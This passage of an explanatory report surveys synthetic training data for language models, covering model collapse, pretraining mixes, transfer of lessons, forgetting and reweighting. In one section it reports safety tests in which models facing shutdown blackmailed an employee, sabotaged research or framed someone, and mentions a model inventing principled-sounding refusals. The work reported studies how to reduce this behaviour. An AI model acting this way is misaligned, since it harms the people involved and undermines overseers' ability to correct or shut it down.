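On average, the first term on the right is $\sigma_t^2$. The second is $\sigma_t^2/n$, because the mean of $n$ numbers varies $n$ times less than a single number does. The expected variance is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_{t+1}^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma_t^2$$

If each generation has $n$ numbers, $(1-1/n)^t$ of the original variance remains on average after $t$ generations. With $n = 100$, that is 90% after 10 generations, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500.

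When estimating variance, statisticians often divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which keeps the expected variance constant across generations. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still falls to zero, with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves only 75% of the original variance. The variance shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average constant. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the outcome of a single run is what matters, since no developer can afford to train many sequences of large models and average them.

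The decline is slow, however. Suresh and colleagues find that the curve loses its spread after roughly $n$ generations, so ten times as much data delays the collapse about tenfold. A language model could decline sooner because it also makes errors in fitting the data. Shumailov and colleagues generated their text with beam search, a method that looks for high-probability sequences, which probably narrowed the range of the text further.

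### Replacing the data or adding to it

In these calculations, each generation's data replaces all earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if developers add the synthetic data to the original data instead.

The answer is simplest to work out for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from $d$ features. Each fitted model labels $n$ examples, with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the next model trains on those labels. If each new set of labels replaces the last, the expected error at generation $t$ is

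$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\times t$$

It grows without limit. If the labels accumulate, the error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The new labels make up only $1/i$ of the data at generation $i$, so their noise adds $1/i^2$ times the first model's squared error. The total squared error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first model.

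Accumulating data also gives later models larger training sets, so the researchers considered a dataset that grows just as fast but comes entirely from the latest model. The sum then becomes $\sum 1/i$, which grows slowly but without limit. The table gives the error in all three cases as a multiple of the first model's.

| Generation | New data replaces old | All new, but growing | Old data kept |
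|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100.00 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Language models followed the same pattern. The researchers pretrained models with 9 million to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories totaling 470 million tokens. Each generation wrote a new set of the same size, and the next model trained from scratch. When the new stories replaced the old ones, every model's error on stories like the originals rose. When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. Models also got worse when the dataset grew but contained only synthetic stories, though more slowly.

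GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the original TinyStories, so this experiment supports keeping the original data, whether people or models wrote it. It does not show whether human text is better.

Accumulation worked less well for a model that generates pictures of faces. Its error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but the model no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses.

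### Eight definitions of collapse

Whether a model has collapsed depends on the definition of model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that disputes the popular account of collapse, found eight definitions in 28 earlier papers. Under three of them, a model collapses if its average error on real data rises at all, rises catastrophically, or grows without limit. Under four others, it collapses if its output loses variety, loses or blurs together common types of example, loses rare cases, or includes invented content unlike anything in the original data. Under the last, it collapses if additional data improves it less than it used to.

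Researchers can agree on a result but disagree about whether it shows collapse. In one experiment, a face generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues, who ran the experiment, called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that collapse had been avoided, since the error had stopped rising.

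Shumailov and colleagues prove that the expected distance between the refitted normal curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the mean, which drifts further away over time, and not from the shrinking variance. The proof can therefore mislead a reader who defines degradation as a loss of variance.

Schaeffer and Koyejo expect that average error won't grow without limit in pretraining, because developers keep their old data, collect more and filter it better. They do expect models to lose some rare cases, but say that nobody knows how many or how quickly. Both also worked on the accumulation experiments, so their assessment is not independent.

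Average error is a poor guide to rare cases. If a phone company's assistant lost the ability to answer frightened customers, its average error would barely change, because those customers send few of the messages. The TinyStories result has the same weakness because the paper reports average error.

### Filtering between generations

Most developers filter synthetic data, but the experiments with OPT-125m and TinyStories did not. Without filtering, even a huge amount of synthetic data may not help. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, a model trained on 10 million unchecked arithmetic examples did worse than the model that generated them, which had trained on one-fiftieth as many. When a sufficiently accurate verifier selected the examples, the new model outperformed the generator.

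*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* extends the test over many rounds. A generator of handwritten digits began with 500 real images. In each round, a verifier kept the 10% of the generator's images that looked most real, and the generator retrained on them. After 40 rounds, the best generator scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, close to the 17.6 scored by a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without a verifier, the output degraded severely.

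The strongest verifier had trained on all 60,000 real images, so the generator indirectly received information from them. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. In a second test, a small language model wrote news summaries and retrained on those that best matched human-written ones. It improved for several rounds and then levelled off. Without this filtering, its score fluctuated around the starting point over 15 rounds.

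Filtering can also make matters worse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) finds that a verifier with only narrow local data removes the variety that repeated training depends on. If the phone company's judge learned only from billing complaints, it might reject good replies about faults, and after a few rounds the training set would contain hardly any. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), when each round used the same amount of data, models trained on output filtered by a reward model improved at first and then declined. When the amount grew each round, they generally kept improving, although some declined after very extensive fine-tuning.

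Most synthetic data in post-training doesn't involve many rounds of training on model output. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) notes that developers often take data from a stronger model and use it for a single round. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why this is safer. In a network where some models train on others' output, it shows that a model collapses only if an unstable source feeds into it, directly or through other models. A model can therefore train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if its generator is stable. The phone company would be safer using a fixed outside generator than retraining its assistant on last month's replies. The assistant would still inherit the generator's faults, but they would not compound with each round.

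### Rewritten pages and generated textbooks

Pretraining uses far more text and is much more expensive to repeat, so a mistake there would cost more. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models to find out how synthetic text affects pretraining. The models had up to 3 billion weights and trained on up to 200 billion tokens, and the work took more than 100,000 GPU-hours.

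The researchers compared ordinary web pages with three kinds of synthetic text as training data. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters wrote all the synthetic text. It rewrote some pages in the style of Wikipedia and others as questions and answers, so an advertisement for a Porsche part became an encyclopedia entry or a quiz about cooling areas. For the third kind, it outlined a ten-chapter textbook based on a web page, then wrote the chapters from the outline alone. The researchers scored the trained models on 15 kinds of real text, including patents, novels and film subtitles.

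| Training text | Compared with web pages alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | No faster |
| One-third rewritten pages, two-thirds web | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster, with larger data budgets |
| Textbooks only | Notably higher loss |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web | Higher loss |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |

A finer search found that the best share of synthetic text in the training data was about 30% for pages rewritten in Wikipedia style. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% in small training runs to 30% in larger ones. For synthetic textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights generated more useful text than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion did no better, and did worse at the Wikipedia style.

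One aim of Kang and colleagues was to test a claim by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. They found no sign of collapse with rewritten pages, but they did see the predicted pattern with synthetic textbooks. The textbooks raised the loss on many kinds of real text, especially for models trained on little data.

"Collapse" may be too strong a word for the textbook result. The experiment covered only one generation, so it couldn't test for decay over several, and the mixture with one-third textbooks eventually beat web pages alone. A model trained only on textbooks may simply be bad at predicting film subtitles. Rewritten pages also keep facts from their sources, whereas a chapter written from an outline depends mostly on what the generator learned in training.

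The speed-up would probably be smaller for a developer who already filters its web pages carefully, because the pages used here were unfiltered and rewriting cleans up bad text. The largest models tested were also small by current standards, and the measured advantage of synthetic text tended to shrink as models grew.

Developers, including NVIDIA, have nonetheless adopted similar methods. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) presents FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens that a model generated by rewriting real web pages. Its pipeline mixes the synthetic text with original web data to avoid collapse.

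### Model output on the web

Keeping old data, filtering output and starting from new seeds make ordinary development much more like accumulation than replacement. But developers also collect model output unintentionally, because so much of it is now on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a model had written or edited text on about 24% of web pages by August 2026. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, and corrected for the errors of two detection programs. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years.

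*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, gives a much lower figure of 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues counted the pages that one detector flagged, without correcting for AI-written pages it missed. Visokay and colleagues made that correction and also left out pages with very little text. These two choices probably account for much of the difference.

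The share is higher among new pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though the Pew Research Center says only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the firm Graphite found that about half of new English-language articles were written mainly by models, a share roughly level since early 2025.

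A crawl that is 24% model output falls below the 30% share that worked best for Kang and colleagues, but their synthetic text was deliberately rewritten from real pages. Much of the text on the web was produced with no such care. The web adds new pages to old ones, as in the accumulation experiments, but developers train on a sample of it, and the human share of that sample shrinks as model output grows. Schaeffer and colleagues report that test error appears to stabilise in this situation too, though nobody had proved that it must.

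Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, so developers can still get plenty of text from before ChatGPT, but that text doesn't cover anything that has happened since. For recent material, they could favour the most widely linked sites. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of pages on those sites contain AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least linked sites. The least linked sites include those of hair salons, rabbit breeders and local clubs, so leaving them out would remove some model output but also human writing on subjects that large sites rarely cover.

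## Whether lessons from synthetic examples carry over to new situations

Whichever pages and examples a developer keeps, no training set contains every situation that a model will meet. Some developers therefore argue that a synthetic set doesn't need to resemble real use, which would make gaps in its coverage much less serious. Their argument has two premises:

1. No dataset can list every situation, so training data has to teach something that carries over to situations it leaves out.
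2. A developer can direct a generator to write data that teaches it.

The first premise applies to human-collected data too. The phone company could save messages for ten years and still get a customer with a new problem. The second premise concerns what generators can do, and most recent experiments test it. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion covers only the situations the lesson carries over to. For example, an assistant that has learned to protect frightened customers may still fail to recognise that a customer who types a single word is frightened.

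### Advice to users and the behaviour of agents

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in tests built on fictional scenarios. In one, a model with access to a company's email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the employee responsible is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the employee.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem in Claude 4 mainly to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats without tools, which gave the model little guidance for acting on its own. The researchers think Claude then fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

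The researchers trained Sonnet 4 further on several synthetic datasets and measured how often it took the harmful option in three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with ordinary good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
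| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

To create scenarios like the tests, Claude invented situations in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. A judge kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well, but training on them lowered the rate of unethical behavior only from 22% to 15%.

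The team then gave the generator extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, and removed those instructions before training. The AI in the new transcripts still behaved well, and now it discussed its values and obligations. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%. Repeating some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per set gave similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

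These scenarios closely resembled the tests, so they provide little evidence about transfer. The advice set is a better test of the second premise, because there the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a threshold, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests ways to speed up approvals.

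Kutasov and colleagues generated the advice set in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave, into short sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft the user's prompt.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and improve it.
5. Generate an answer, with instructions to follow the constitution.
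6. Have Claude review the conversation beside the relevant section and rewrite the answer to fit it better.

Skipping the review of the prompts raised the rate of harmful actions only to 2%, a change within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19%, close to the 22% of the model with no added training. Training on ethical dilemmas therefore helped very little unless the answers were of high quality.

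The advice set also did best on an older automated assessment of many kinds of bad behaviour, ahead of both sets that resembled the tests. This supports the first premise, since training on close copies of a test can improve the test result without fixing the wider problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on such copies, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. The two models also differ in other ways.

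The near-zero rate on the three tests probably makes the training look somewhat more effective than it is. The team used these tests to compare many datasets, so the best-scoring one may partly suit these particular tests. The automated assessment is a better check. Sonnet 4 also wrote the advice it was then trained on. It could already write a thoughtful answer when instructed to, and training made it do so without the instructions. Teaching a model something it can't do at all may be harder.

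### Documents that describe good behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues also used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on articles, stories and other documents instead of chats. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, divided each into subtypes, and wrote several documents for each subtype. Some were blog posts, papers or podcast transcripts about the constitution. Others were stories about AIs that behave well, often in difficult everyday conversations. A separate instance of Claude then reviewed and rewrote each document.

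With a large set of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The rate kept falling as the team added documents, up to about 350 million tokens. The document set was far larger than the advice set, and more bad behaviour remained after training on it. But the two experiments started from different models and used different measures, so they don't establish which method is better.

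The team also converted documents into chats in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude answers. The documents taught the facts of the constitution better than the chats did, possibly because a base model has learned most of its facts from documents. A chat that states an unfamiliar fact might teach the model that assistants make things up. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions.

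Later training could erase such lessons, so the researchers followed four versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning. Three had trained on documents about the constitution, and they did better than the fourth throughout. However, the reinforcement learning also aimed at harmlessness, so it encouraged the same kind of behavior as the documents.

### Google DeepMind's four tests

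Google DeepMind applied similar methods to Gemini 3 Flash, using the short list of traits it had used to generate its synthetic conversations. Each conversation contained one request for advice and one answer. The team chose four tests that differed from these conversations in specified ways.

| Test | Gemini's situation | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | It plays a therapist to a client, played by another model, whose delusions escalate | A long conversation under pressure |
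| Broken constraints | It could meet a target by breaking a rule | Tools and a strong incentive |
| Agentic misalignment | It handles email and faces a threat to its goal or its independence | Tools and several turns |
| Audit | Another model has five turns to make it violate a particular trait | Pressure that adapts to its answers |

Chat training improved results on all four, with gains ranging from mild to significant. Training on documents helped on most and often added to the gains from chat. The team needed many weeks to get any benefit from documents, and early versions could recite the traits without reliably acting on them. A developer who only asks a model about its values could therefore mistake memorised facts for a change in behaviour.

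The final models kept most of their general ability, but earlier ones did not. When the team trained a finished model on synthetic data alone, its behaviour sometimes collapsed in strange ways. Mixing in the ordinary fine-tuning data helped a lot. The synthetic conversations contained no tool calls, so without ordinary data Gemini sometimes became worse at using tools. This can look like good behaviour, because a model that can't operate a tool may make up a reason not to use it, which can register as a principled refusal in a test.

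Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind trained a model on answers that people had written. Their experiments are good evidence that lessons from synthetic data can carry over, but they don't show whether lessons from human data would carry over better. The advice set is small enough to make that comparison feasible. Three million tokens is about 2.25 million words, which ten people each writing 5,000 words a day could produce in nine working weeks. Finding ten people who could apply a long constitution as consistently as Claude did in its final rewrite might be harder.

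### When the lesson does not carry over

Doubts about transfer from synthetic data go back at least to 2023, when many small developers were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of such answers. Crowdworkers rated the models as competitive with ChatGPT. But more targeted tests showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's style far better than its abilities, and that on tasks the training data barely covered, fine-tuning had closed little or none of the gap between the base models and ChatGPT.

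That result dates from when base models were weak and datasets were small, and distillation has since produced much stronger models. It still matters for judging transfer, because when a model answers fluently, it can be hard to notice how narrow its learning was.

More recent work tries to control what a model learns when its examples fit more than one rule. Suppose the phone company's assistant trains on replies that always recommend a small, cheap plan. These replies fit both "save the customer money" and "recommend small plans", which lead to different advice for someone who uses a lot of data. *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), by Chloe Li, Wichers and colleagues, first trains a model on synthetic documents about the specification it should follow, then on chats. Google DeepMind, which based its own trial on this method, summarises the paper as finding that the documents can shape how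 a model generalises from the chats, and that explaining the reasons for a behaviour can help further.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how robustly lessons from synthetic documents carry over to new situations. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. One model read documents about AIs that follow a charter of fair rules, and another read about AIs that choose the cheapest crew. Both then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which the two motives led to the same choice. The documents determined what each model learned from these examples. When the researchers made the motives conflict, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

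The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour the opposite motive. The first model now followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%. Fewer than 100,000 tokens of examples had outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. This is less surprising given that the other 8,028 examples gave no evidence about which motive to follow. But real datasets often contain a few such conflicts. If 2% of the phone company's old transcripts show staff pushing expensive plans, they could undo the lesson of the documents. Chatting with the assistant might not reveal the change, because the first model still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

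Baines and colleagues tested the second premise more directly by leaving some rules out of the examples. The documents covered all seven clauses of the charter, but the examples demonstrated only five. On the other two, training on the documents raised one model's score from 19% to 53% and another's from 26% to 37%. These gains shrank when the researchers removed demonstrations of these clauses from the documents, leaving only descriptions. In a second setting, an invented version of Python, models applied the undemonstrated rules less often after training on examples of the others. Most of these results come from a single training run, and Anthropic may have better methods than the public ones the researchers copied. Even so, describing a rule seems to be a weak substitute for demonstrating it.

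OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports even weaker transfer. OpenAI took a model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, and another on the same number about AIs that choose badly. It then trained both copies, and a third that had seen neither set, to reason using mathematics, coding and similar tasks. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies scored in the expected order. On most chat tests, the first two scored about the same, and on tests of agents, all three did. In one chat test, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs behaved better than the copy trained on documents about good ones.

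OpenAI's documents came to about 340 million tokens, roughly as many as Anthropic's largest set, so quantity probably doesn't explain the different results. OpenAI's documents described AIs in fictional scenarios, while many of Anthropic's explained Claude's character. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness. The effects of document training may last only if later training supports them, but neither company varied these conditions one at a time.

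### Text the model would have written itself

Gemini's trouble with tools is an example of forgetting, in which training on one task damages abilities that the task doesn't use. Forgetting gives developers a separate reason to train on model-written text, provided the text is on-policy, meaning that the model being trained might have written it anyway. A model needs to change less to learn from such text, so its other abilities should suffer less, whether or not the new lessons carry over to new situations.

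In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught a small Qwen model mathematics, science or tool use. They trained some copies by supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers and others by reinforcement learning on the copies' own answers. When the two methods reached similar scores on the new task, the copies trained by supervised fine-tuning had lost much more of their ability on unrelated tests. The loss depended on how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task from those of the original model, measured by KL divergence. A curve based on this divergence explained about 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

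The distance is smaller with on-policy data because most tasks have many right answers. Let $p$ be the model's original distribution over answers to a prompt, $S$ the set of right answers, and $q$ any distribution that contains only right answers. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\log p(S)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is zero only when $q$ equals $p(\cdot\mid S)$. So $p(\cdot\mid S)$ is the closest distribution to the original model among those that produce only correct answers. A developer gets this distribution by sampling the model's own answers and discarding the wrong ones.

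Suppose that when the phone company's assistant explains a bill, it starts with the charge 60% of the time, starts with the tariff 30% of the time, and wrongly promises a refund 10% of the time. Training the assistant on its own acceptable answers raises the first two to 67% and 33%, a distance of $-\log 0.9$, or 0.11, from the original assistant. Training it instead on staff-written examples that all start with the tariff moves it a distance of $\log(1/0.3)$, or 1.20. Both methods stop the false refund promises, but the staff examples move the assistant 11 times as far because they also teach it to always start with the tariff, which customers may not care about.

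The researchers tested the explanation on a small image network that had learned to classify both handwritten digits and clothing. They retrained it to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct answer for an even image. Fine-tuning on arbitrarily chosen correct labels damaged its ability to recognise clothing more than reinforcement learning did. But fine-tuning on labels calculated to be the correct ones closest to the network's original answers did even less damage than reinforcement learning, so the choice of examples mattered more than the training method.

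*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in larger models. The table gives results in percentage points for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The fine-tuning answers came from a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

| New task | Gain, fine-tuning | Loss elsewhere | Gain, reinforcement learning | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
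| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing the usual penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference in most cases. Models trained with a simpler algorithm learned less but still forgot little. Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data is the main reason for the low forgetting.

They also measured how fresh that data has to be. A model that generated its answers once, before training, and learned from the correct ones still forgot a lot. When it generated new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, it forgot little or nothing and scored about as well on the new task as when it trained on the larger model's answers. A static dataset soon stops being on-policy because the model changes as it learns. The phone company would therefore need a model to regenerate its examples during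 training, since doing this with annotators isn't feasible.

These experiments are often relevant to the choice between human and synthetic data, but they didn't compare the two. In *RL's Razor*, the fixed answers came from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for science. Since the text that caused the forgetting was synthetic, the argument counts against distillation as well as human writing. Human answers might cause even more forgetting, because Wu and Khatua found them less predictable to Qwen than another model's answers, but this inference hasn't been tested.

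### Turning demonstrations into on-policy data

Self-distillation is meant to teach a model the content of a demonstration without its unfamiliar wording. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one model in two roles. The student is given only the question and writes an answer. The teacher is the same model with an expert's demonstration added to its prompt, and it gives a probability for each token the student might write next. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

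On one set of tool-use problems, a Qwen model solved 42% without demonstrations and 100% with them, so the model with demonstrations could teach the model without them. Its answers with demonstrations were also closer to the original model's (a distance of 0.68) than those of a model fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations (1.26). In another test, a model trained with this method learned three skills in turn and kept the earlier ones, while a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning lost each skill as it learned the next. The phone company could use this method with replies written by its best agents, so that the assistant would learn from their knowledge but use its own wording.

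The term also covers an older method, which *iSDFT* (2026) distinguishes from this one. In the older method, the model generates the training text once, and the developer fine-tunes the model on that fixed dataset. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this should preserve old abilities less well. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), models learned coding from a teacher that saw feedback on their attempts. They forgot less when they trained on their own answers than when they were fine-tuned on the teacher's, which supports the distinction.

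On-policy training text doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its earlier skills, however. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the same feedback-based method to mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. With a fixed teacher, the model's mathematics score rose from 33% to 56% after the first stage, then fell to 34% by the end. Its tool-use score finished at 10%, down from 49% before training. When the teacher was continually updated from the student, the model collapsed at the third stage and never recovered. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which was also on-policy, learned more slowly but finished above the original model in every category.

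Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to how detailed the teacher's guidance is. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each answer one score, whereas self-distillation corrects every token, so the student also copies the teacher's mistakes and formatting habits. If the teacher then learns from the student, those habits grow stronger in the next round. Updating the teacher every ten steps worked better than updating it constantly. The damage was worst on tasks that partly resembled the training task, such as difficult science questions after training in mathematics, so a developer who tests only very different abilities could miss it.

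### Classifiers tested on real text

The claim that synthetic data need not resemble real use is easiest to test with classifiers, because a developer can train one on generated text and count its errors on real text. McKenzie and colleagues did this in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) with probes, which are very small classifiers that read the activations inside a language model. They trained the probes on synthetic examples to recognise conversations that might lead to serious harm, and the probes generalised well to varied real-world datasets. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models given the same task, using roughly a millionth of the computation.

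This is encouraging for the phone company, which needs to notice frightened customers and has few examples of them. But a probe has an advantage over a model learning to write replies, because the language model already represents much of what makes a conversation dangerous and the synthetic examples only have to train the probe to detect it. The results for the travel assistant described earlier are less encouraging. Even with varied writing styles in the synthetic dialogues, the better classifier misclassified a quarter of real users' messages.

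Pecher and colleagues also trained their classifiers on human-labelled text, which gives a comparison that the other transfer experiments lack. Synthetic examples were more useful for some tasks than for others. For recognising what a user wants, as few as ten synthetic examples let the small models beat the large generator. The generator already judged sentiment well, and no small model fine-tuned on synthetic examples clearly beat it. On English sarcasm, fine-tuned models beat the generator by 12 points, but adding more synthetic or human examples barely helped, and models trained on human examples stayed up to 4 points ahead of those trained on synthetic ones.

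As in Ashok and May's experiments, the human examples had an advantage because they came from the same datasets as the tests. A company that trains on last year's messages and tests on this year's would have a similar advantage, but one that launches in a new country would not. Pecher and colleagues didn't test whether human examples still outperform synthetic ones when the test data comes from a different source.

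## How synthetic sets are moved towards real user behaviour after launch

Where what a model learns from some examples doesn't carry over to others, the mix of examples matters, and before launch developers have to guess it. The phone company can consult its old inbox or a public collection of chats, but customers may write differently to an assistant than to a human agent, and their requests will depend partly on what the assistant turns out to do well. Hired testers may also differ from real users. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) expect contractors who talk to an assistant for a research dataset to be more alike, more articulate and more guarded than real users.

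After launch, the company can use logs to see how often each kind of conversation occurs. Ratings and other reactions, such as a customer asking the same question again, give some idea of whether an answer worked. Failures reveal situations that nobody thought to include in the synthetic set. For InstructGPT, OpenAI largely replaced the prompts its annotators had invented with prompts from customers.

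### Reweighting the first set

The simplest correction keeps the synthetic text and changes how much each example counts in training. Let $p(x)$ be the share of conversations of kind $x$ among users, and $q(x)$ the share in the synthetic set. Each example of that kind gets the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Training multiplies the example's loss by this weight. If $\ell(x)$ is the average loss on conversations of kind $x$, then

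$$\sum_x q(x)\,w(x)\,\ell(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,\ell(x)$$

The left side is the weighted average over the synthetic set, and the right side is the ordinary average over the mix of conversations that users produce. The two are equal only if the synthetic conversations of each kind resemble the real ones. For example, weighting by topic doesn't correct for synthetic customers who are all more polite than real ones.

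Suppose the phone company launches with 10,000 synthetic conversations, of which 60% are about bills, 30% about changes of plan and 10% about faults. It then finds from its logs that faults are much more common than it assumed.

| Topic | Synthetic conversations | Share among users | Weight | Count in training as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | 6,000 | 30% | 0.5 | 3,000 |
| Changes of plan | 3,000 | 30% | 1 | 3,000 |
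| Faults | 1,000 | 40% | 4 | 4,000 |

The mix is now right, but the company has lost some of the value of its data. A mistake in a fault conversation counts eight times as much as one in a billing conversation, and 40% of the training depends on only 1,000 examples. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{10{,}000^2}{6{,}000\times 0.25+3{,}000\times 1+1{,}000\times 16}\approx 4{,}900$$

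The 10,000 weighted conversations are worth about as much as 4,900 drawn from the users' mix in the first place.

Generating new data is often better than reweighting. If the company replaced 3,000 billing conversations with 3,000 new ones about faults, it would have the right mix without reweighting. This would cost about $30 at the price Banerjee and colleagues paid for synthetic helpfulness pairs, which was about a cent each. Reweighting makes more sense when examples are expensive, or when the developer can't describe the missing data well enough to generate it.

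Reweighting can't add a kind of conversation that is absent from the synthetic set, because $q(x)=0$ and there is no example to weight. The company's first 1,000 conversations had this problem because they included no angry customers. If the company generated only ten angry conversations to represent the 15% of real customers who were angry, each would need a weight of about 15, the set of 1,010 would have an effective size of about 340, and the assistant might memorise the ten.

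The weights also depend on a good estimate of $p(x)$. A sample of 500 logged conversations is enough to estimate the share of a common topic such as faults, but it can easily miss a rare kind of message.

### Weights for text that is hard to sort

Real messages differ in topic, tone, length and spelling at once, and no developer can count every combination, so researchers estimate the weights from the text. In *Few-shot LLM Synthetic Data with Distribution Matching*, Ren, Jia and colleagues (2025) convert real and synthetic texts into embeddings, then learn a weight for each synthetic text so that the weighted average of the synthetic embeddings matches the average of the real ones. They sample the final training set according to those weights.

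The gains were small. On one sentiment test, a small classifier trained only on real data scored 92.5%. Adding a random sample of the synthetic data raised the score to 92.9%, and a weighted sample raised it to 93.3%. Matching an average also has a weakness, since two sets can share an average and still differ greatly, as the Danish search queries did in length.

Huawei tried the method in its app store, where people search by typing fragments and misspelt names that a generator rarely produces unprompted. Over a week, adding weighted synthetic queries to the training data raised one measure of advertising revenue by 2.86%. The control model was trained only on real queries, so the gain could have come from the weights, the extra data or both. *Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal* (Kuo, Liao and colleagues, 2024) also reports gains from weighting synthetic text for small classifiers, using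 only a tiny amount of real data to guide the weighting.

### Turning failures into new scenarios

Developers can also use logs to decide what synthetic data to generate. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a cycle from real conversations to synthetic training data to a test of the next model.

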